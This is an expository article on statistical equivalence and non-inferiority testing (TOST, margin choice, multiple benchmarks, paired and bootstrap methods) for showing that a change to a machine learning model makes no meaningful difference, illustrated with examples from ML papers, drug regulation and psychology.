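# Establishing that an intervention changes nothing in machine learning experiments

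## Why failing to find a difference does not show that there is none

Machine learning researchers often want to show that a change to a model made no difference. They delete a layer, store the weights in fewer bits, switch off one component or add a safety filter, then find that the scores are about the same. When they conclude that the change had no effect, engineers ship the smaller model, and people trying to explain the network stop considering the component. But the researchers usually have only a null result, meaning that they detected no difference between the two conditions. They want to show equivalence, meaning that the true difference is smaller than a stated margin, δ, in either direction. Two systems count as the same for a given purpose if they differ by less than δ, which researchers have to fix before they see the data.

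A null result supports equivalence only if the experiment was precise enough to rule out the differences that matter, and many machine learning experiments are not that precise.

### How far scores move when nothing has changed

A trained model's score depends partly on chance, through both the training run and the test items. A run is one complete training of a model from one random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and the order of the training data. Training again from another seed changes the score. An item is one question or example in a test set, and a different set of equally hard questions would also have given a different score. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, model these two sources of noise separately because they need different remedies. A larger test set reduces the noise from items,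 but only more runs will average out the variation between trainings.

Scores often vary as much between repeated training runs as the effects under study. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three training runs of a 3-billion-parameter baseline that differed only in the seed. On BLiMP, a test of grammatical knowledge, the baseline's scores spanned 1.6 points, and the apparent effect of the training method under study ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9, depending on the seed. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, reports that benchmark accuracy swings by 2 to 4 per cent with random initialisation or data order in models of about 1.3 billion parameters. The test in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) had 1,000 items, which implies an error of about ±3.4 points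 from the choice of items, and the variation between training runs was roughly twice that.

Many comparisons between large models have only one run per condition. *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (2026) describes this as common practice in language-model pretraining, because repeating full runs often costs too much. That is a fair reason, but readers can't tell from a single run how much the result of a second would have differed.

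### Three runs against three

Suppose a team trains a baseline three times and gets accuracies of 71.2, 72.0 and 71.6 per cent. The team then removes a component, trains three more models and gets 70.9, 71.9 and 71.1 per cent. The averages are 71.6 and 71.3, a drop of 0.3 points.

The usual next step is a significance test, which starts from a null hypothesis, nearly always that the true difference is zero. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as far from the null hypothesis as the observed one, if that hypothesis and all the test's other assumptions were true. By convention, researchers call a difference significant when p is below 0.05.

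In this example the runs have standard deviations of 0.40 and 0.53 points. The standard error of the difference, meaning how much the difference itself would vary if the team repeated the whole experiment, is therefore

√(0.40²/3 + 0.53²/3) ≈ 0.38 points.

The observed difference is about 0.8 standard errors from zero. With so few runs, a difference at least that large would turn up about half the time even if the component did nothing, so p is about 0.5. The team writes that removing the component "had no significant effect", which is true. In the abstract, the team shortens this to "had no effect", a claim the six numbers do not support.

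A confidence interval shows the problem. It is the range of true differences that the test would not reject given the data, and if the assumptions hold, 95% intervals contain the true difference in 95% of repeated experiments. Here the interval is the observed difference plus or minus about 2.9 standard errors. The multiplier would fall to about 2 with many runs, but it is larger here because the scatter is estimated from only three. The interval runs from about −1.4 to +0.8 points. It includes zero, but it also includes a loss of 1.2 points, so a team that would refuse to give up a full point of accuracy still does not know whether it has done so.

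The p-value of 0.5 is also easy to misread as a 50% chance that the component is useless, or as mild evidence that the true difference is zero. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, list both readings among 25 common errors. The p-value is calculated by assuming that the null hypothesis is true, so it cannot also be the probability that the hypothesis is true. Nor does it favor zero, because the true difference that fits these data best is −0.3, and zero is exactly as far from that value as −0.6 is. Anyone who takes p = 0.5 as support for no effect must accept equal support for a drop of 0.6 points when the component is removed.

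Confidence intervals seem to help readers. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of empirical studies, found that people who see results as confidence intervals are less likely to state flatly that an effect is present or absent. They still tend to overstate how certain it is that the interval contains the true value.

### Small experiments and large ones

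The power of a test is the probability that it gives a positive result when a specified condition is true. For an ordinary significance test, this is the probability of finding a difference when there is a true difference of a particular size. If runs really scatter by about half a point, as in the example, a test comparing three runs with three others has about an even chance of detecting a true loss of one point. For a true loss of half a point, the chance is about one in six, so a team that removes a component that adds half a point will get a null result about five times out of six.

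Researchers who hope to report "no significant difference" have an incentive to run weak experiments, because using fewer seeds and a noisier benchmark makes that result more likely. Low statistical power is also a problem in safety testing. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that eight standard test suites would detect a drop in the rate of unsafe answers from 1% to 0.5% between 15% and 59% of the time, depending on the suite. On the weakest suite, a safeguard that prevents half of all unsafe answers would usually appear to have no effect.

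Medical statisticians have objected to this inference for decades. The best-known objection is *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995), a short note in the *BMJ* that criticized calling a clinical trial "negative" when it had merely failed to reach significance. One of its examples was a trial comparing two treatments for bleeding veins. The trial enrolled 100 patients, although a reported calculation had called for 1,800, and it had a 5% chance of reaching significance if there was a real difference large enough to matter to doctors. The investigators concluded that the treatments were equally effective, but their confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

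Even many non-significant results do not show that an effect is absent, because they can be significant when combined. Altman and Bland also describe 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks, of which only five reached significance. The pooled trials showed a 22% reduction in deaths, and the long run of non-significant results had delayed recognition of the treatment. Greenland and colleagues point out that five independent studies that each give p = 0.10 combine to p = 0.01.

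In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) applied the warning to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. They write that when a test falls short of significance, the data contain too little evidence of a difference, and noise may be hiding one. Small samples can also suggest a difference where there is none. In their running example, five runs each of two algorithms gave p = 0.031, although the two performed equally well.

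Very large experiments have the opposite problem, because differences too small to matter become statistically significant. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, compared compressed language models with their originals, item by item, on a suite of benchmarks. For one 70-billion-parameter model, storing the attention cache (the model's working record of the text so far) and computing attention in 8-bit numbers lowered accuracy by 0.29 points. This drop was significant when they pooled the benchmarks, which gave 20,282 items (one-sided p = 0.025). The same drop on 1,000 items, with the two versions disagreeing at the same rate, would have given a p of about 0.3. Another compression of the same model lowered accuracy by 0.20 points, with p = 0.063. Those two p-values do not justify calling the first version damaged and the second lossless. A significance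 test cannot determine whether a loss of 0.29 points matters, because that depends on what the model is for.

### Four possible verdicts

Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (*Beyond “non-significant” results*, *PNAS*, August 2026) still count reading a non-significant result as showing no difference among the most widespread misreadings in the scientific literature. They explain that a result can miss significance either because there is no meaningful difference or because the experiment was too small or too noisy to detect one reliably. Telling these cases apart requires a margin as well as a p-value.

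Once researchers have set a margin, they can check whether the data rule out a difference of zero and whether they rule out every difference at least as large as the margin. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes the four possible combinations of results. The table applies them to the three-run example and some variations on it, all with the same scatter between runs and a margin of one point.

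| Verdict | Runs per model | Observed difference | 95% interval | Rules out zero? | Rules out a full point either way? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Different | 3 | −1.5 | −2.6 to −0.4 | yes | no |
| Equivalent | 30 | 0.0 | −0.2 to +0.2 | no | yes |
| Both | 30 | −0.3 | −0.5 to −0.1 | yes | yes |
| Undecided | 3 | −0.3 | −1.4 to +0.8 | no | no |

(The standard equivalence test, two one-sided tests, uses a slightly narrower 90% interval for the last column. The verdicts here come out the same.)

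"Both" describes a real difference that is too small to matter, so the two findings don't contradict each other. A careful team should often expect this result, since removing part of a network rarely has an effect of exactly zero. In the table, "both" and "undecided" differ only in the number of runs. Lakens's textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* illustrates this with a psychology experiment in which two groups differ by 0.32 points on a mood scale and the margin is half a point. The result is undecided with 15 people per group, but with 200 per group and the same averages and spreads, the groups are both significantly different and equivalent.

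An ordinary significance test has only two outcomes, so it combines these verdicts in pairs: "significant" covers "different" and "both", and "not significant" covers "equivalent" and "undecided". It is a mistake to read every non-significant result as "equivalent", because in small experiments most are undecided. Knopov and Shvai wrote their paper after running into such a case. An earlier study by Knopov had compared two ways of training a classifier, with two runs each. The scores were within 0.006 of each other on a scale where 1 is perfect, which is inside a margin of 0.01, but the equivalence test still returned p = 0.33. The two methods may well be equally good, but four runs could not establish that.

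### What people claim when they claim that nothing changed

In machine learning these claims come in five main kinds.

- A part is unnecessary: Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, argue this for the normalization layers of GPT-2, an early language model.
- A cheaper version is as good: Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examines compressed models whose makers promise "negligible degradation".
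- A component is not used: researchers ablate it, which means removing or overwriting it, and the score stays put.
- A safeguard costs nothing: the model is as accurate and helpful with the safety measure as without it.
- A safeguard does nothing: the model produces harmful output as often as before.

The evidence needed depends on the claim. Someone choosing a cheaper model or adding a safeguard would welcome a gain, so they only need to show non-inferiority, meaning that the changed system is not worse than the original by more than the margin. Someone claiming that a component is unused has to rule out changes in both directions, and more data may not be enough to do that. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) describes switching off all 18 attention heads in one layer of Geneformer, a model of gene activity,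 and getting exactly the baseline score. That could mean the heads do nothing for the task, or that other parts of the network can do the same work. In other experiments, the method of switching off a component (the ablation) is itself faulty. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares a naive way of zeroing a head with a corrected one on a copying task, and finds that the measured effects are essentially uncorrelated (r = 0.057) and that the two lists of the five most important heads do not overlap. If an ablation doesn't switch off the intended component, the score can stay the same however many runs and items the experiment has.

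## Testing for equivalence with two one-sided tests

To show equivalence, researchers have to reverse the usual null hypothesis. They assume that the change made a difference at least as large as the margin δ, and look for enough evidence to reject that assumption. A small or noisy experiment therefore makes equivalence harder to show, because weak evidence is unlikely to reject the assumption.

Write Δ for the true difference, the changed system's score minus the original's, so that a negative Δ is a loss. The null hypothesis is |Δ| ≥ δ. This covers both a loss of δ or more and a gain of δ or more, and the standard procedure, two one-sided tests (TOST), tests each of them separately. If d is the observed difference between the averages and SE is its standard error, the statistics are

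L = (d + δ) / SE for the loss, and

G = (d − δ) / SE for the gain.

These are ordinary t statistics, except that they measure distance from −δ and +δ instead of from zero. Let c be the value that a t statistic exceeds 5% of the time by chance. Researchers rule out the loss if L is above c, rule out the gain if G is below −c, and declare equivalence only if they rule out both. The p-value of the procedure is the larger of the two tests' p-values.

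In the three-run example from the previous section, in which a team removed a component, d is −0.3 points and SE is about 0.38. With a margin of one point, L = 0.7/0.38 ≈ 1.8 and G = −1.3/0.38 ≈ −3.4, while c is about 2.18. The team can rule out a gain of a full point (p ≈ 0.015) but not a loss of a full point (p ≈ 0.07), so the verdict is "undecided". The team has not shown equivalence, though more runs might, and this result is not evidence that removing the component does harm.

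The value of c depends on the degrees of freedom, which reflect how well the data pin down the scatter between runs. The usual choice is Welch's version of the t-test, which allows the two models to scatter by different amounts. For standard deviations s₁ and s₂ from n₁ and n₂ runs, the degrees of freedom are

(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)² / [(s₁²/n₁)²/(n₁ − 1) + (s₂²/n₂)²/(n₂ − 1)],

which comes to about 3.7 here. With many runs, c falls toward 1.645.

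### The same test as a confidence interval

A little algebra turns the two tests into a check on one confidence interval. The condition L > c means that d + δ > c·SE, or

d − c·SE > −δ.

Likewise, G < −c means that d − δ < −c·SE, or

d + c·SE < δ.

Both conditions hold exactly when the whole interval from d − c·SE to d + c·SE lies between −δ and +δ. Because c cuts off 5% in one tail, this interval leaves out 5% on each side, so it is the 90% confidence interval.

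Using a 90% interval to test for equivalence gives an error rate of at most 5%, not 10%. Suppose the component is worth exactly one point, so that Δ = −δ. The team can then wrongly declare equivalence only if it wrongly rules out the loss, which happens 5% of the time. It must also rule out the gain, and this extra condition can only make the error rarer. The same reasoning applies to a true gain of one point. Because Δ can't be a large loss and a large gain at once, the two 5% risks don't add. Using a 95% interval instead would mean running the test at a 2.5% error rate.

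The table shows how the example changes with more runs if the averages and spreads stay the same. The fourth column gives the largest observed difference, in either direction, that would still pass.

| Runs per model | 90% interval | p for equivalence | Largest passing difference | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | −1.1 to +0.5 | 0.07 | 0.17 | Undecided |
| 10 | −0.7 to +0.1 | 0.002 | 0.63 | Equivalent |
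| 30 | −0.5 to −0.1 | < 0.001 | 0.80 | Different and equivalent |

With three runs, the two averages would have had to agree to within 0.17 points. If the runs had varied slightly more, so that c·SE exceeded one point, even identical averages would not have passed. Knopov and Shvai could not have passed whatever their averages were, because with two runs per method their 90% interval was almost four times as wide as the range from −δ to +δ.

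The verdict in the last row, different and equivalent at once, also occurs in real data. Knopov and Shvai found it when they compared two learning rates for fine-tuning the language model BERT, using 25 matched pairs of runs. On MNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, the rates differed by 0.40 accuracy points, with a 90% interval of 0.28 to 0.52. This interval excludes zero but lies well within a margin of one point. On SST-2, which tests whether a model can classify film reviews as positive or negative, the interval was 0.67 to 1.01, which exceeds the one-point margin by 0.01 but lies within a two-point margin. Reporting the interval next to δ lets readers see such near misses and apply their own margin.

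### Where the test came from

The test comes from drug regulation. A company that wants to sell a generic drug has to show that the drug delivers about as much active ingredient to the blood as the original. In the 1980s many analysts did this by running an ordinary significance test and, if the difference was not significant, estimating the test's power to detect a difference as large as the margin. If the estimated power was at least 80%, they declared the drugs equivalent. Schuirmann (1987) called this method the power approach in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*.

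Schuirmann, a statistician at the US Food and Drug Administration, showed that this procedure, which a machine learning researcher wary of weak null results might well reinvent, can pass an imprecise study and fail a more precise one. In one of his examples the margin is 20 units and the observed difference is 10. With a standard error of 6, the difference is not significant and the estimated power is high enough, so the drugs pass as equivalent. With a standard error of 2, the same difference is significant, so they fail, even though the more precise data make a true difference of 20 much less plausible. Under TOST, the less precise study fails and the more precise one passes.

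The power approach also has no fixed error rate. Schuirmann calculated that, for drugs that differ by exactly the margin, the chance of wrongly declaring equivalence could reach 6% in a small study and nearly 10% in a larger one, with the maximum approaching 20% as studies grew. In very precise studies, however, the approach almost never declared drugs equivalent when their true difference was only 60% of the margin.

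Schuirmann also criticized a rival procedure that took the difference between the two one-sided p-values as the overall p-value. A study with p-values of 0.44 and 0.40 provides almost no information about either a loss or a gain, but that rule would give it a p-value of 0.04 for equivalence. "There is such a thing as an inadequate study," he wrote, and such a study should have no chance of passing.

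Regulators still use the interval form of TOST. As Tomek and colleagues describe the rule, the 90% interval for the ratio of the new drug's average to the original's must lie between 0.80 and 1.25. Because 1.25 is 1/0.80, the two limits are the same distance from no change on a logarithmic scale. This kind of margin also suits machine learning measures that people naturally compare as ratios, such as running time.

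Psychologists took up the test much later. Lakens published a primer in 2017 with a spreadsheet and an R package, partly because earlier introductions to the method had lacked convenient software. Researchers were then repeating well-known experiments, often without finding the original effect, and needed a way to tell whether such a result was evidence against the effect or merely inconclusive. One original study had reported that exposure to organic food made people's moral judgments harsher. In a repeat with 184 people, the two groups averaged 5.25 and 5.22 on a seven-point scale. With a margin of 0.384 points, Lakens's test gave p = 0.004, which ruled out an effect that large.

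AI researchers have used the method mostly in studies of people and of individual test items. *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* planned equivalence tests on 467 participants to compare tests written by ChatGPT with the originals, using a margin of 0.2 standard deviations fixed in advance. As of October 2026, Knopov and Shvai knew of no earlier work that had applied this kind of test to repeated training runs.

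### When a gain does not matter

A team that only wants to show non-inferiority can drop the test for a gain and keep the test for a loss. It then needs only the lower end of the 90% interval to be above −δ. The table lists the test for each kind of claim.

| Claim | What the data must rule out | Test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model works as well without this part | A loss of δ or more | Non-inferiority |
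| The cheaper version is as good | A loss of δ or more | Non-inferiority |
| The safeguard costs nothing | A loss of δ or more in accuracy or helpfulness | Non-inferiority |
| The model does not use this component for the task | A loss or a gain of δ or more | Equivalence |
| Two training methods are interchangeable | A loss or a gain of δ or more | Equivalence |
| The safeguard does nothing | A fall of δ or more in harmful output, and a rise if it could backfire | One-sided, or equivalence |

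The same experiment can support a claim in one row and not in another. Suppose a team trains ten models with a component and ten without it, with the same spreads as in the example, and the models without it score 0.8 points *higher*. The 90% interval is about +0.4 to +1.2. An engineer can delete the component, because the interval excludes any loss. A researcher can't conclude that the model was ignoring the component, because it may have been lowering the score by more than a point. The team may switch to the engineer's claim after seeing the data, since the test for a loss has a 5% error rate by itself, but it should then write "not worse" rather than "equivalent".

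Knopov and Shvai wanted a two-sided margin for their comparison of training methods, even though they were making a practical decision. The newer method was more complicated, but a gain beyond the margin would have justified the extra work. A loss beyond the margin would have ruled it out as a replacement. Either result would have contradicted the claim that the two methods were interchangeable.

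A non-inferiority test needs less data than an equivalence test when the true difference is about zero. In an example from *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, with a margin of half a standard deviation and 90% power, the equivalence test needs 88 observations per group and the non-inferiority test needs 70. Switching to non-inferiority wouldn't help in the three-run example, because the team had already ruled out the gain, and dropping that test leaves the p-value at 0.07.

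Repeated non-inferiority tests can also let small losses add up. If a team makes five changes in a row and each lowers the true score by half a point, each new model could pass a test with a one-point margin against the model before it. The final model would be 2.5 points worse than the original. To prevent this, the team has to keep comparing new versions with the original.

### Claims about many benchmarks

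Papers often report that a change left performance the same on a suite of benchmarks. If the claim is that the systems are equivalent on all k benchmarks, all k tests have to pass. Each test can use the usual 5% threshold, with no correction for multiple testing. Suppose the change actually lowers performance by the full equivalence margin on one benchmark. The overall claim is then false, and the team will make it only if the test on that benchmark wrongly passes, which happens at most 5% of the time regardless of the other tests. Statisticians call this an intersection–union test, and TOST is itself an example with two parts.

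The correction is necessary in the more familiar case where any single positive result would count as a finding. It is also necessary if the team wants a separate verdict for each benchmark, such as "equivalent on seven of the ten", because the chance that at least one verdict is wrong grows with their number. With ten benchmarks, the simplest correction tests each at 0.5% instead of 5%, which means using 99% intervals instead of 90% ones. Dropping the three benchmarks that failed and claiming equivalence on "all seven" has the same problem, and it also hides from readers that ten were tested.

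Requiring equivalence on every benchmark protects against false positives, but it makes the claim very hard to establish. If each of ten independent tests has 80% power, all ten will pass only 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11% of the time, even if the change has no effect on any of them. To have an 80% chance of passing all ten, a team needs about 98% power on each, which takes roughly 1.8 times as many runs. Scores from the same trained models are usually correlated, so in practice the chance may be better than 11%. It can never exceed the power of the least powerful test, though, so one small, noisy test set can keep a team from establishing equivalence across the whole suite.

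Averaging the benchmarks into a single score avoids this difficulty because equivalence on average is a weaker claim. In Knopov and Shvai's comparison of training methods, the methods' averages over five test sets differed by less than the margin of 0.01, but the newer method was 0.028 better on one test set and 0.012 worse on another. These gaps come from two runs per method, so they may be noise. Even a firm result on the average, though, would not have shown whether the methods differed on particular test sets.

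### When the standard t-test does not fit

The formulas above assume that the runs are independent, that their averages are roughly normally distributed, and that the observed scatter estimates the true scatter reasonably well. Machine learning experiments can violate each of these assumptions.

Runs are not independent when the team matches them, for instance by fine-tuning both versions from the same pretrained checkpoint. The right analysis is then a paired test, which applies the two one-sided tests to the differences within each pair. Pairing can change the conclusion. If the runs in the example had been matched in the order the previous section listed them, the differences would be −0.3, −0.1 and −0.5, with a standard deviation of only 0.2. The 90% interval would be −0.6 to 0.0, and three runs per model would be enough to establish equivalence.

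That gain depends on a correlation of 0.94 between the two sets of scores, and reusing seed numbers may not produce such a correlation. In a comparison of two optimizers on small image classifiers, Knopov and Shvai found a correlation of −0.23 between runs with the same seed, and the paired test gave a larger p-value than the unpaired one (0.024 against 0.010). For the learning rates on SST-2, the correlation was +0.48 and pairing lowered the p-value from 0.125 to 0.059. Researchers should decide whether to pair runs when they design the experiment, rather than try both tests and keep the better result. Sorting the scores and pairing best with best would create an artificial correlation.

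Rare failures are more dangerous, because they can make a harmful change look equivalent. Suppose removing a component makes one training run in 20 collapse and lose 40 points, but leaves the rest unchanged. The average loss is two points, twice the margin in the example. Yet a set of five runs will contain no collapse 77% of the time, so the test may wrongly indicate equivalence far more often than its nominal 5% error rate. No test can detect a failure that is absent from the data. Researchers can only train more models and report the failure rate separately. Milder failures occur in practice. Among 1,000 trainings of one small image classifier that Knopov and Shvai analyzed, the worst tenth were at least two points below the median, and the worst was eight points below.

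With two runs per model and a small test set, both models may get identical scores in both runs, which makes the standard error zero and the t statistic undefined. Knopov and Shvai count such cases as failures to show equivalence, because the scores match by a coincidence of rounding, which doesn't prove that the measurements are perfectly precise.

When a few extreme scores dominate the averages, a rank-based test may be better. The calculator that Tomek and colleagues released with their article includes the Brunner–Munzel test, which estimates the probability that a randomly chosen run of one model beats a randomly chosen run of the other. Ties count as half, so 0.5 means neither model tends to win. The equivalence margin must then be a range of probabilities, such as 0.4 to 0.6, rather than a difference in points. If each model's scores have a standard deviation of only 0.1 points, a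 model that is 0.2 points better wins about 92% of the time. A rank-based test would then show a clear difference between the models, even if 0.2 points is too small to matter.

The bootstrap is useful for measures that have no simple formula for the standard error, such as a composite of several scores. The researcher draws runs at random from the existing ones, with replacement, recalculates the difference, and repeats this thousands of times. If the middle 90% of the results lies within the margin, the systems count as equivalent. But two or three runs contain too little variety to resample. In simulations with two runs per method and large variation between seeds, Knopov and Shvai found that a nominal 95% bootstrap interval contained the true difference only 84% of the time. With five to eight runs, this rose to 94–95%. Intervals made by resampling only the test items, while treating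 the trained models as fixed, contained the true difference between the methods about 53% of the time, and adding runs did not help. With three runs or fewer, Knopov and Shvai recommend the ordinary Welch interval, which is wide because the variation between runs is hard to estimate from so few.

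## Choosing the smallest difference that matters

With a wide enough margin, almost any two systems count as equivalent in an equivalence test, so researchers need to justify the margin δ they choose. They usually justify it as the smallest effect size of interest, meaning the smallest difference that would change a decision or a theoretical conclusion.

### What a loss costs

The most direct method is to work out how large a loss would reverse the decision. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* gives an example from health economics. People would pay about $40 to $50 to avoid a day of eye irritation, so a treatment that costs $20 a year has to prevent about half a day of irritation per person to be worth buying.

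A company can set the margin for a compressed model by comparing what compression saves with what the extra errors cost. Suppose it answers a million customer questions a month, compression would save it $20,000 a month, and each extra wrong answer costs $2 in staff time. It breaks even at 10,000 extra wrong answers, which is a loss of one percentage point in accuracy. If each wrong answer cost $20, it would break even at a tenth of a point. The break-even loss is the largest margin the company could justify, because at that loss it gains nothing from compression. If it wants to keep at least half the saving, it should use half the break-even loss. It also has to check that a one-point loss on its benchmark corresponds to a one-point loss on its customers' questions.

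### Turning a difference in loss into compute

People who train language models often compare them by their loss, which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to each correct next token. The unit is the nat. A rise of 0.03 nats sounds negligible, and most people have no sense of what it costs. A scaling law, a formula fitted to many training runs, can convert it into computing power. A common form is

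L(C) = E + A·C^(−α),

where C is the training compute, E is the irreducible loss that no amount of compute would remove, and A·C^(−α) is the reducible loss.

Take α = 0.15 and a reducible loss of 0.77 nats as illustrative values, and suppose that a change to the model raises the reducible loss to 0.80. To get back to 0.77, the team has to multiply its compute by a factor k such that 0.80·k^(−0.15) = 0.77. This gives

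k = (0.80/0.77)^(1/0.15) ≈ 1.29,

or about 29% more compute.

| Rise in loss (nats) | Share of reducible loss | Extra compute to undo it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.005 | 0.6% | 4% |
| 0.01 | 1.3% | 9% |
| 0.03 | 3.9% | 29% |
| 0.05 | 6.5% | 52% |

A team can also set the margin by working backwards from the most extra compute it would accept. If that limit is 5%, the margin is 0.77 × (1.05^0.15 − 1), or about 0.006 nats.

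The easiest mistake is to use the total loss instead of the loss above E. If E is 1.70, the total rises from 2.47 to 2.50, and the formula gives 8% instead of 29%. The answer also depends on the exponent. Offsetting the same rise takes 47% more compute if α is 0.10 and 21% more if it is 0.20. The method assumes that the changed model improves with compute along the same curve as the original. If the damage grows with scale, offsetting it will take more compute than the estimate.

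### Keeping part of a known benefit

Drug trials often base the margin on the benefit of the existing treatment. Suppose an established drug prevents four deaths per 100 patients compared with a placebo. With a margin of four deaths, a new drug could pass even if it prevented no deaths. Regulators therefore require evidence that the new drug preserves part of the benefit, often half. They also use a cautious estimate of that benefit. If earlier trials put it between two and six deaths, they take two, and preserving half of that leaves a margin of one. A machine learning team that wants to replace a training step with one that needs fewer resources can set its margin the same way, provided that it has measured how much the step improves the results and that the step still helps the current model as much.

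*Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026) used a similar argument. Forty-seven volunteers rated how closely ten chatbots' answers to 62 questions matched experts' answers. Two chatbots deviated from the experts by 47% and 49%, and the other eight by 77% to 81%. To show that those eight were equivalent, the researchers used a margin of five percentage points, arguing that this was tiny compared with the gap between the two groups, which ranged from 30 to 48 points across subject areas. All 28 pairs passed, and 24 still passed with a margin of three points.

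That gap is a result of the same study, so it can't explain a margin chosen before the data came in. It was also only 19 points in one of the six areas, professional knowledge. More importantly, a large gap between good and bad chatbots doesn't show that five points is unimportant. Five points is 0.2 on the study's five-step rating scale, and evidence that users don't notice a difference of that size would have been a better justification. The passes are also puzzling, because the published confidence intervals imply that Llama and ChatGPT would not have passed the unpaired test described in the paper at five points (p ≈ 0.17), although they probably would have passed a paired test.

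### Engineering tolerances

Engineers often work to a fixed tolerance. MLPerf is a set of speed benchmarks for AI hardware and software run by MLCommons, an industry consortium. Companies may speed up a model by using less precise arithmetic, as long as its output stays close to that of a reference version. For the language model Llama 2 70B, a submission must score above 99% or 99.9% of the 32-bit reference, depending on the category, on three measures of how many words and phrases its answers share with the expected answers. The reference scores 44.43 on one of these measures, so the stricter category allows a loss of 0.04 points and the looser one 0.44. The larger Llama 3.1 405B must reach 99% of the score of a 16-bit reference. For the image classifier ResNet-50, MLCommons' *MLPerf Inference* results page lists a target of 99% of 76.46% accuracy, which allows a loss of about three-quarters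 of a percentage point.

A shared tolerance stops each company from choosing whatever margin its own product can meet. AIwire (2025) called MLPerf's limits a "real-world filter" on the gains from low precision, in a year when the median speed on Llama 2 70B doubled, partly because of 4-bit arithmetic. MLCommons' account of the Llama 2 benchmark explains why it chose those three measures but gives no reason for 99% or 99.9%. It does give a reason for its speed limits, which allow at most 200 milliseconds per token because that is roughly 240 words a minute, about as fast as people read.

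Psychologists set margins by asking people when they notice a change. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* describes a study in which people who said their mood had changed "a little" had mood ratings that moved by 0.26 to 0.28 points on a five-point scale, which suggests a margin of about 0.3. A developer could show users answers from pairs of models with known differences in score and find the difference at which users start to prefer one.

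A tolerance stated as a percentage of accuracy also becomes looser relative to the error rate as models improve. A model that is right 99% of the time could fall to 98.01% and still meet a target of 99% of its original accuracy, while making nearly twice as many mistakes. When errors are rare and serious, as in many safety evaluations, the margin should apply to the error rate. MLPerf's targets also apply to the measured score, with no allowance for sampling error, so a submission just above the target has not passed a non-inferiority test.

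### Predictions and earlier experiments

When testing a theory, the margin should come from what the theory predicts. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* describes a study of the idea that women's faces redden during the fertile phase of their cycle as a signal to men. The researchers found more redness, but too little for the naked eye to detect. A signal to men would have to be visible, so the result counted against the theory even though the effect was real.

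Suppose someone claims that a single attention head does the copying in a model that scores 90% on a copying task, where guessing would score 10%. Ablating the head should lower the score by most of those 80 points. An experiment that rules out a drop of 20 points or more refutes the claim, so 20 points is a reasonable margin. The same margin would be far too wide for showing that the model doesn't use the head, since a head whose ablation lowers the score by 15 points would pass.

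Many published findings come with no prediction about the size of the effect. For these, the textbook recommends the psychologist Uri Simonsohn's method, which sets the margin at the effect that the original study had a 33% chance of detecting. If the original compared five training runs with five others, the margin is about 1.1 standard deviations, or a little over half a point when the standard deviation across runs is half a point. A larger experiment that rules out an effect of this size shows that the original was too small to reliably detect whatever effect remains, but not that the remaining effect is too small to matter.

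### Why noise is a poor guide

Machine learning researchers often call a change harmless because the difference is within the normal variation between training runs. DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model (2024) gives this reason for training in 8-bit arithmetic. In tests on two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss from 16-bit training, which DeepSeek considered well within training randomness. Under the illustrative scaling law above, undoing a 0.25% increase in loss would take about 5% more compute. That may be an excellent trade, but only because 8-bit arithmetic is much faster.

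The noise floor, meaning the variation between runs when nothing has changed, determines how small a difference an experiment can detect, not how small a difference matters. Random variation raises some models' scores and lowers others', so it averages out, but a change that lowers the expected score by 0.4 points does so for every model trained with it. If the margin is set to the noise floor, a noisier benchmark also lets larger differences count as no change. Margins in standard deviations have the same problem, since half a standard deviation is 0.2 points when the standard deviation is 0.4 points and 1 point when it is 2. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* recommends setting margins in the original units for another reason, which is that estimating the standard deviation from the same data biases the test.

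Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, set a margin close to the noise floor. The paper uses probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, to predict errors that the model's confidence doesn't reveal. Carmichael scored each probe by a correlation, which ranged from about 0.09 to 0.38 across models. Linear probes and small neural networks were equivalent over ten models with a margin of 0.03. That margin was twice an empirical tolerance of 0.015, the most that any model's score varied among its three best layers.

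The tolerance shows that the choice among the good layers hardly matters. Whether a difference of 0.03 matters depends on how many more errors a monitor would miss, which can be roughly estimated from Carmichael's other results. With monitors that flag 10% of tokens, the probe on a model scoring 0.31 caught 11.4% of errors that a confidence check had not flagged, while probes on two models scoring about 0.09 caught 8.4% and 9.7%. At that rate, a difference of 0.03 corresponds to about 0.3 percentage points of errors, which many users could accept. So the margin may be reasonable, though not for the reason given. The verdict also covers only probes trained with matched settings. When Carmichael tuned the neural-network probes, they beat the linear ones by more than 0.03 in 8 of 11 comparisons.

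### Exclusion bounds

Researchers without a defensible margin can still report an exclusion bound, the tightest margin that their data would support. They calculate it after the experiment, as the end of the 90% interval that lies farther from zero:

bound = |d| + c·SE.

In the running example, where a team removed a component, the bound is 1.1 points with three runs per model, 0.7 with ten and 0.5 with thirty.

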